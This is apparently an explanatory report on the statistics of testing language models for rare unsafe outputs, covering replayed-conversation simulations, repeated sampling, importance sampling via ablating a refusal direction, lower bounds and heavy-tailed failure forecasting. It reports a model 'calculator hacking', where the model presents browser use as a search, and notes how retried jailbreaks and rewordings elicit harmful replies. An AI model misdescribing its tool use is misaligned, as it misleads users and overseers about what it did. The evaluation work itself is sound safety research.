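Qiu proposes taking the estimate from earlier results instead. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten randomly chosen earlier systems were used to predict how much the spread of scores would grow when 40 tasks came from two or more repositories. For a typical other system, the prediction was within 3% of the measured value. A safety team could do the same with older models that failed some of its templates, if it assumes that failures cluster in the new model as they did in the old ones.

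Test results can also be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with templates. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which each test result can depend on the one before it. A program that fails on slightly more than 1 demand in 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. If the results are perfectly correlated, the program either passes all the tests or fails all of them, and its chance of passing them all is nearly 0.9999, however many there are.

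Even a slight suspicion that test results are correlated can greatly weaken what clean tests show about safety. In one of their examples, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has seen 100,000 clean tests and wants an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds with 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound is about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor gives a probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation, the bound becomes 1 in 10. More clean tests don't fix this, because the results would also be clean if the tests were all easy or the grader were missing failures. Oddly, a few failures would help, since they would show that the tests can produce failures and that the grader can detect them.

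The 1 in 10 is a worst case, because Salako and Zhao calculate it from the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's few stated beliefs. They find other situations in which assuming independence does little harm. For instance, if the assessor thinks the software may contain no faults at all, clean tests never undermine confidence. That exception could cover a simple reactor protection system, but it is hard to see how it could cover a language model. Salako and Zhao already exclude self-driving cars from it because those cars rely on machine learning.

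### Forecasts from replayed conversations

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues choose the user messages at random, so each type of request appears about as often as in real use, and testers don't have to list the types or guess their shares. The models also judged the replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real ones.

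Each simulation produces a forecast for 20 categories. Eleven concern content, such as hate, extremism or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine concern conduct, such as lying about tools or showing signs of treating the conversation as a test. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly and then ran the same graders on real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They revised the forecasts after the release because they had improved the simulation, but did so before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also had data for similar retrospective comparisons on three earlier models in the series.

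The simulation was good at predicting whether the real rate of a given kind of forbidden content would rise or fall from one model to the next. OpenAI had hard-prompt scores for 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had scored 0.0% unsafe, so the scores could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

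It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The previous model had done this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had checked 10,000 replayed replies for this behaviour alone, it would have had about an 84% chance of a perfect pass, meaning no cases found, at the forecast rate. With 10,000 real replies, the chance would have been about 3%.

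Williams and colleagues checked whether the choice of conversations caused this miss. They had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, which guaranteed the right mix of requests, and compared the results with what it had really done. Most of the largest errors remained, so the choice of conversations does not seem to have been the cause. These errors came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, including how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test therefore needs a realistic setting as well as representative prompts.

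The researchers also compared the simulation with a much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. They had preregistered a prediction that the simulation would do better, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not more accurate on average by their preregistered measure. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. That comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must do badly wherever there was a large change, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. Still, large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method can never predict them.

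The researchers also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies (0.003%), the threshold discussed earlier. Their search after release found none. The evidence that such a search works comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later searched a simulation of that model's release. It was fairly common by then, so the case is little evidence of how well the search would find rarer misbehaviour.

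Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations, and predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better were right about 64% of the time. This is surprisingly good for data that old, but WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT's own earlier models and may be a worse guide to another company's users.

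Even OpenAI's recent logs cover only part of its traffic. The study excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programmers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Finding no failures in this sample would put no upper limit on the failure rate in the excluded traffic. A very large sample could also miss a rare enough failure, and extrapolating to such failures takes other methods.

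The mix of conversations also changes over time. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was changing its system prompts during those weeks. News, school terms and new products affect what people ask. Using more recent conversations reduces this problem, but they can't cover a kind of use that doesn't exist yet. If a new model can run a user's online shop and the old one could not, the logs contain no conversations in which the model runs a shop. In the weighted sum, that type of conversation has a share of zero in the sample and an unknown share after release, like the untested languages in the invented suite.

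## Why one run of each test is not enough

A language model can refuse a request and then agree to it when someone asks again in the same words. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less probable token. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it always takes the most probable one.

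Each prompt therefore has a per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that one sampled response to it is a failure. Let q now stand for that probability. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k runs is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose one jailbreak in the developer's suite works 1 time in 100. A single run has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance of seeing it work at least once is 9.6% in 10 runs, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. If somebody posts the jailbreak on a forum after release and 1,000 people try it once each, it will work for about ten of them.

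One clean run is therefore weak evidence about a prompt. By the formula for the 95% upper bound, it rules out only values of q above 95%. Three clean runs lower the bound to 63%, and 100 lower it to about 3%. A model can also pass a whole suite by luck. If 50 of the developer's 1,000 prompts each fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail, the model has a 60% chance of a perfect pass when each prompt runs once. With ten runs of each prompt, the chance is below 1%.

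Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many replies it takes to get the first unsafe one. If runs are independent, the average is 1/q, where q is the probability that a single run gives an unsafe reply. They point out that real attempts are often not independent, because a regenerated reply may depend on earlier ones and an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The formula fits a person who pastes the same text into a new conversation each time, but someone who learns from the refusals will probably need fewer attempts.

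*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's replies to the same request change. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and a grader labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 partly to rounding differences in the graphics chips and partly to inconsistent grading. For Llama 3.1 8B, requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable.

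For the same model, a single reply matched the verdict from all the runs 92.5% of the time, but agreement is a poor measure of whether a test has missed something. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20 and complies once, the overall verdict is a refusal. A single run will match that verdict 95% of the time, and every run that matches it misses the failure.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

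In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any jailbreaks. For each request, every model gave one greedy reply and then 10,000 sampled replies at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

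| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed only one request, but more than a sixth of the requests could elicit a harmful reply.

Some of the increase between the two columns may come from the change of decoding method, not the larger number of replies. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling at temperature 1.0 often picks a less probable one. One sampled reply at temperature 1.0 would be a fairer baseline. The models are also small and don't reason before they answer, so the figures can't be carried over to the much larger models that companies now release.

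Ten thousand replies also give the grader 10,000 chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would report a failure on 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues used a small language model as the grader and acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. The Olmo result limits how much grader error can explain. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo showed a failure, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate on Olmo's replies can't have been much above 1 in 50,000.

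### More failing prompts at the same failure rate

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), independent researcher Broadwater gave 90 prompts to four models at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures in the longer test. Two models had nearly the same score in the shorter test, 0.978 for Gemma 3n E4B and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the longer test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of replies and GPT-OSS in 7.8%, although most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, not harmful advice.

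The formula predicts the drop in clean prompts, but repetition can't explain the gap between the scores and the failure rates. Running the same prompts more often makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't change it on average. Part of the gap comes from the short test giving half credit to replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped. With the same half credit, Gemma's 100 runs would score about 0.88, still well below 0.978, so something besides the scoring and the number of runs must have differed between the two tests.

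Broadwater's second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), uses the same method and calibration results, so it is not independent confirmation. In its short test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three runs. For most prompts, the estimated failure probability settled only after 20 to 50 runs. The paper concludes that tests with few runs systematically underestimate the risk.

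Running each prompt more times can reveal many more prompts that sometimes produce unsafe replies, even when the overall share of unsafe replies barely changes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of replies were unsafe in the short test and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% in both tests, but the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

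Five runs were therefore enough to measure how often these models failed across the suite, but not to find which prompts could make them fail. For Gemma, five runs missed about 70% of the prompts that the long test found. Some of those extra prompts may be false alarms, since a human who checked 200 replies disagreed with the grader on a fifth of them. Still, readers can easily take "no failures" to mean that none of the prompts works against the model, and a single run of each can't support that conclusion.

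### Borrowing failures from a worse model

Angell and colleagues needed more than 3 million replies from each model for their table. Even that was too few to measure a failure probability of one in a million on any single prompt. They therefore used importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. The tester draws replies from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, and then corrects for the alteration by giving each failure a weight. The estimate is

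$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{r(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here x₁ to x_k are replies from the altered model. The original model writes reply xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model writes it with probability r(xᵢ). The grader's score h(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the altered model's replies fail, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each failing reply. The estimate is then half of 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

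To make the altered model, the researchers compared the original's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. Removing too much makes the estimate unreliable, because the altered model then writes replies that the original almost never would, and the result depends on a few replies with very large weights. So they also blended in the original model's probabilities, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the combination that gave the steadiest estimates.

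The method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling, but it needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, it could estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 replies the ordinary way would have only a 5% chance of seeing such a failure.

The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer has these for its own model, but an outside tester who can only send prompts usually does not. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every reply that the original can. But a sample of a few hundred replies can miss a kind of failure that the alteration did not make more common. The estimate will then be too low, and the data will not show that anything was missed.

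Even an accurate estimate of failure probability applies to only one wording of a request, so repeated runs of that wording can miss a high risk of failure on another. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. Phi-4 had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million when asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but 19% when asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". The 19% figure came from the worst of 25 rewordings, so it is not typical, but the estimates for many requests shifted by several orders of magnitude.

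### What a lower bound adds

After a run of clean replies, ordinary statistics gives an upper bound on q and a lower bound of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to raise the lower bound. It treats all possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model supplies the probability of each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching any point in the tree. A program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Whenever the grader judges a partial reply harmful, the program adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total.

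The total can never exceed the true failure probability, because it leaves out only harmful branches that the program has not reached. The search relies on guesses about the model's internal activity. A bad guess wastes time and leaves the total lower than it could have been, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply, which gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 1 in 1.7 million. The two bounds differed by a factor of about 80,000, but the budget allowed only about 70 ordinary replies, and a longer run could have lowered the upper bound considerably.

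A positive lower bound shows that the model can fail on a prompt, which an upper bound alone cannot show. The search also produces the harmful replies themselves, which a developer can study. The lower bound also gives a minimum for the expected number of failures. If a million people a day sent that request under the same settings, the model would give a harmful reply at least once every two days on average.

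Some of the other lower bounds were far too small to matter by themselves. For Phi-4 they ranged from zero to about 3 in 100 trillion. The true probabilities could be much higher, and a bound of zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model can't be certified as safe. That follows if "safe" means that failure is impossible, which was Dijkstra's standard for programs, but if it means that the failure rate is low enough, the conclusion depends on how large the lower bound is.

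The guarantee also depends on the grader, which here was mostly a list of three words. In an experiment about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the grader counted a reply as harmful because it named a common networking package, even though the reply had first warned that hacking is illegal. The method also needs access to the model's internals, as importance sampling does.

### More prompts or more runs

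Suppose the developer can do 100,000 runs. It could run 100,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts 100 times each, and every run might pass either way. If the 100,000 prompts are a random sample of real use and all of them pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 0.003%.

Running each of 1,000 prompts 100 times is like writing 100 prompts from each of 1,000 templates. If a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, the 99 runs after the first add no information. Passing every run doesn't rule this out, so without further assumptions the upper bound on the failure rate stays at 0.3%.

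Repeats face a similar limit when some tests fail and the aim is a precise score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of an average score over N prompts with R runs each as

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{N}\left(B+\frac{W}{R}\right)$$

B measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and W measures how much the runs of a single prompt vary. Repeating prompts reduces only the part of the variance that comes from W. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions. Repeats can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as we like, but estimating accuracy on the wider population that precisely requires new prompts. If new prompts cost nothing and the total number of runs is fixed, the variance is lowest with one run per prompt.

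Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Counting the five runs as five separate problems would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems.

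New prompts do cost something, however. If a new prompt costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the best number of runs per prompt is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

On the programming problems, the ratio of variance within problems to variance between them (W/B) was about 0.28, so five runs each would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. Repeated runs may be more useful for rare safety failures, because W/B is at least 9 if the model fails no prompt more than 10% of the time. Runs can also be very cheap. Broadwater estimates that generating and grading 50 replies to each of 225 prompts costs about 95 cents for a small model, while an expert may need an hour to write one good prompt about biological weapons.

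Repeated runs are also the right choice when a particular prompt matters in itself. An attacker with a jailbreak that works 1 time in 100 can keep retrying until it succeeds, even if the average failure rate over the rest of the suite is low. The developer then has to decide which prompts to run hundreds of times. *Position* (2025) suggests running every question a few times, then giving the most extra runs to those whose results varied most. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of five runs per prompt to predict which apparently clean prompts would fail later. For Qwen, the 10% of clean prompts that the program ranked riskiest included 25% of those that later failed. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well.

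Both methods need variation in the results, and a perfect pass has none. If every trial run is clean, the rule in *Position* divides zero by zero, and the Broadwaters' program has no failures to learn from. As with templates, the developer would have to rely on the failures of older models.

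## Rare inputs and rare, severe failures

A chat model gets some requests thousands of times a day and a great many others once a year or less. If the rare requests together make up much of the total, the distribution is heavy-tailed. Schwarzer and Niekum note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that real prompts are distributed this way.

The rule of three holds even when real use includes a long tail of rare requests. If a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.3%, however many kinds of request people make. The derivation uses only the probability that a random conversation fails, and a kind of request too rare to appear in the sample usually adds little to that probability.

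But besides a bound on the overall rate, developers usually want to know that the tests covered what users do, that fixing failures is making the model much safer, and that a low failure rate means little harm. Heavy tails make all three conclusions less reliable.

### Requests that no test has touched

Suppose someone sorts conversations into types and ranks the types from most to least common. Under a power law with exponent s, the type at rank r has a share of use proportional to r^−s. A random sample of n tests will usually include the types whose share is well above 1/n and miss those whose share is well below it. The share drops to 1/n at a rank proportional to n^(1/s). If s is above 1, all the types beyond rank R together have a share proportional to R^−(s−1). Putting the two together, the share of use that belongs to untested types shrinks in proportion to

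$$\left(n^{1/s}\right)^{-(s-1)} = n^{-(1-1/s)}$$

At s = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as many tests divide the unseen share by only about 2.2. Dividing it by ten takes a thousand times as many. The bound on the overall failure rate falls much faster:

| Random tests, all passed | Use in untested types (s = 1.5) | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 0.03% |
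| 100,000 | 2.0% | 0.003% |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 0.0003% |

In the top row, 9.4% of use is of types that nobody tested, but the model is very unlikely to fail on all of it. About 94 of the 1,000 tests would each have been the only example of its type, and the model passed those too. A model that usually failed on rare types would have failed some of them.

The clean result is therefore evidence about rare types as a group, but almost none about any particular type. If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations, the model could fail on it every time and add only 0.01% to the overall failure rate. If a news story then raises that type's share to 1%, the overall failure rate rises to at least 1%, and the old bound no longer applies because the operational profile has changed.

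Nobody knows the right exponent for a chat model, but testers can estimate the unseen share without one. Alan Turing found the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that appeared exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of tests:

$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests, estimates the unseen share because the two quantities have nearly the same expected value. A type with share pᵢ is missing from n random tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected unseen share is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all types. The same type appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing this probability over all types and dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the expected unseen share after n −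 1 tests. In the example, 1,000 tests would turn up about 140 types, 94 of them once, so the estimated unseen share is 94/1,000, or 9.4%.

Marcel Böhme brought this estimate to software testing in his 2018 paper *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*. He applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme compares the tool to an ecologist catching animals, and each newly reached piece of the program's behaviour to a new species. After a fuzzing campaign finds no bugs, there is still some chance, called the residual risk, that the next input would reveal one. If an input that triggers a first bug also counts as a new species, this risk can be no higher than the chance of finding any new species.

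The estimate fails when earlier results guide later tests. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them, so their chance of hitting a given bug rises as the campaign goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in 2021 that the standard estimates put the risk far too low in this case, and that an engineer who trusted them might stop testing orders of magnitude too soon. They developed estimators that correct for this. Much the same problem arises when people probe a language model and follow up promising attempts.

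The Good–Turing estimate is harder to apply to language models because conversations don't divide into definite types the way a program divides into branches. If every distinct wording counts as a type, nearly every test is the only one of its kind and the estimated unseen share is close to 100%. If the types are ten broad topics, the estimate is zero. The estimate is also a poor substitute for the rule of three. When a random sample contains no failures, 3/n gives a tighter bound on the failure rate whenever more than three types appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing testers how much of real use they have not yet examined.

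### Why fixing failures helps less and less

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults in the company's large software products caused trouble for customers. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of faults that caused errors often and were discovered early in a product's life. Because each fix could also introduce a new error, a typical customer with a mature product did better to fix most faults discovered later only after running into them.

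If 5,000 customers run the program all the time, a fault that each would see about once in 5,000 years appears somewhere about once a year. A product may contain hundreds of such faults.

The same pattern slows testing. Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model to failures recorded while testing a command and control system. After each failure, programmers tried to fix the fault that caused it. The model then estimated the average running time to the next failure.

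| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the program became less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini caution that this is one program and one model, but they saw the same diminishing returns consistently in their other work. A better statistical model would not help, because the failures contain too little information.

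If failures come from a very large number of rare causes (a heavy tail), fixing the ones found in testing may achieve almost nothing. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, compares two hypothetical cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, and each kind occurs on average once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing will turn up every kind about ten times, and with luck engineers can fix them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, and each occurs on average once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing will reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

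A clean test result is no evidence of which car is which. Both have the same chance, about 90%, of driving 100,000 miles without a surprise, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. Failures are much more informative. In a billion miles, each car meets about 1,000 surprises. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, nearly all of these are of a kind seen more than once. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 are of a kind seen only once, and the Good–Turing estimate gives a 99% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. A developer can start to learn which situation it is in only if its suite records a few failures.

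Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. In the abstract of his position paper, which appears in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He makes a firmer claim about today's robotaxis in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that they cannot collect every rare case, and that they effectively admit this by relying on remote human assistants.

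Many rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign around. A list of the objects the car encountered in training would not show that one of these situations was missing.

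In his arithmetic, Koopman assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Retraining a language model on one failure may also improve its answers to related requests, which would make his example too pessimistic. But retraining may also fail to fully correct even that one failure. Koopman cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

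### Rare failures that do most of the harm

A failure rate counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Suppose a minor failure does 1 unit of harm and happens in 1 conversation out of 10,000, while a severe one does 1 million units and happens in 1 out of 10 million. With 10 million conversations a day, there would be on average 1,000 minor failures and one severe failure each day, and the severe one would do a thousand times as much harm as all the minor ones combined.

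A suite of 1,000 random tests would miss the severe failure 99.99% of the time and the minor one about 90% of the time, so it is much more likely to catch the failure that hardly matters. Eliminating minor failures would reduce the failure rate by 99.9% but the expected loss by only 0.1%. Halving the severe failures would halve the expected loss and leave the failure rate almost unchanged.

A clean result puts an upper bound on the expected loss only if we know the largest loss a single failure can cause. If that loss is L, the expected loss per conversation is at most 3L/n. Here that bound is 3,000 units, about 30,000 times the true expected loss.

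The costs may themselves follow a power law. Suppose the chance that a failure costs more than c units is c^−α, for c of at least 1 and α above 1. The worst 1 in N failures then account for a share of the total harm equal to

$$N^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

This has the same form as the formula for the unseen share of use. At α = 1.1, the worst 0.1% of failures account for 53% of all harm on average, and the worst one in a million for 28%. Even a developer who had recorded several hundred real failures and estimated the harm from each could easily greatly underestimate the average harm.

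Koopman calls severe crashes a kind of inverse lottery win. In his example, someone who estimated Powerball's payouts from a million purchased tickets would probably see no prize of $1 million or more, although those prizes are the reason people play.

Testers can run more tests in conditions where severe failures are likely, then correct the results for that oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for later versions of their deployment simulation, which would include more of the conversations likely to go wrong. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a version for physical machines. Testers use a statistical model, fitted to earlier test results, to estimate which conditions lie near the boundary between safe behaviour and failure. They draw some of the new tests from that region and the rest from normal operation, and weight each result by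 how likely its conditions are in normal use. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone, this method produced tighter upper bounds on the failure rate than ordinary random testing.

The correction is only as accurate as the weights. For a car following another car, engineers can say how often each combination of speed and distance occurs. For free text, they would need to know how often people send each kind of dangerous request, and a very rare kind may not appear in the logs.

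Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by choosing their own distribution of prompts. They start with a batch of random prompts, keep the fraction that drew the worst replies, say the worst tenth, and generate variations whose replies are at least as bad. They repeat this until some replies cross the chosen threshold, then multiply the fractions to estimate the probability of crossing it. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the last batch crosses the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

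With as few as 200 queries, the method estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies. The method needs a severity score for every reply, and length is easy to score. But it creates prompts by using a second language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text, so Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The models' results also varied considerably depending on which second model supplied the prompts.

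### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from samples that contain none. A pass or a fail is a single bit of information, but two prompts that both pass can differ greatly in how close they came to failing. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of queries and estimate the per-prompt failure probability of each one, which they call its elicitation probability.
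2. Turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score spreads out the very small probabilities. It is about −2.6 for one in a million, −1.9 for one in a thousand and 0.4 for one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S is that share and a is negative.
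4. Extend the line. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 the line runs from a score of −2.3 at 1 query in 100 to −1.8 at 1 in 1,000. Each further factor of ten then adds 0.5 to the score:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability |
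|---|---|---|
| 100 (sample) | −2.3 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1,000 (sample) | −1.8 | 1 in 420 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.3 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 11% |
| 10 million (forecast) | 0.2 | 44% |

If the developer ran each of the 1,000 sampled queries once, the model would almost certainly pass every time. But the forecast is that a day's worth of such queries would include one that elicits the failure nearly half the time.

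The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of S becomes a straight line far into the tail. Jones and colleagues give a heuristic argument for expecting this family, by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training, but their main evidence is that the forecasts worked.

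They tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the worst ones.

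| | Straight line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. But 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. The baseline's errors averaged a factor of about 250 and were usually in the dangerous direction. When forecasting what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, the baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with 6 or 7 for the line.

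Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to real use, sampling whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a telltale keyword. Predictions for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. When no sampled query produced the keyword more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

None of this works if every run passes, because a query with no failures has an estimated failure probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, which can't be plotted. When fewer than ten queries had a nonzero estimate after 100 replies each, Jones and colleagues sampled 500 per query. The importance sampling method that Angell and colleagues later developed can estimate much smaller probabilities, at least for a developer with access to the model's weights.

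### Whether the sample has reached the tail

The forecast assumes that the line through the ten worst sampled queries continues through the worst queries in deployment. Suppose that 1 query in 3,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 72% chance of containing no such query. Its ten worst queries could then lie on a perfect line, and the forecast for 10,000 queries would stay at 2.5%. But the real 10,000 would almost certainly include a query that uses the trick, so the worst query would succeed 50% of the time, twenty times the forecast.

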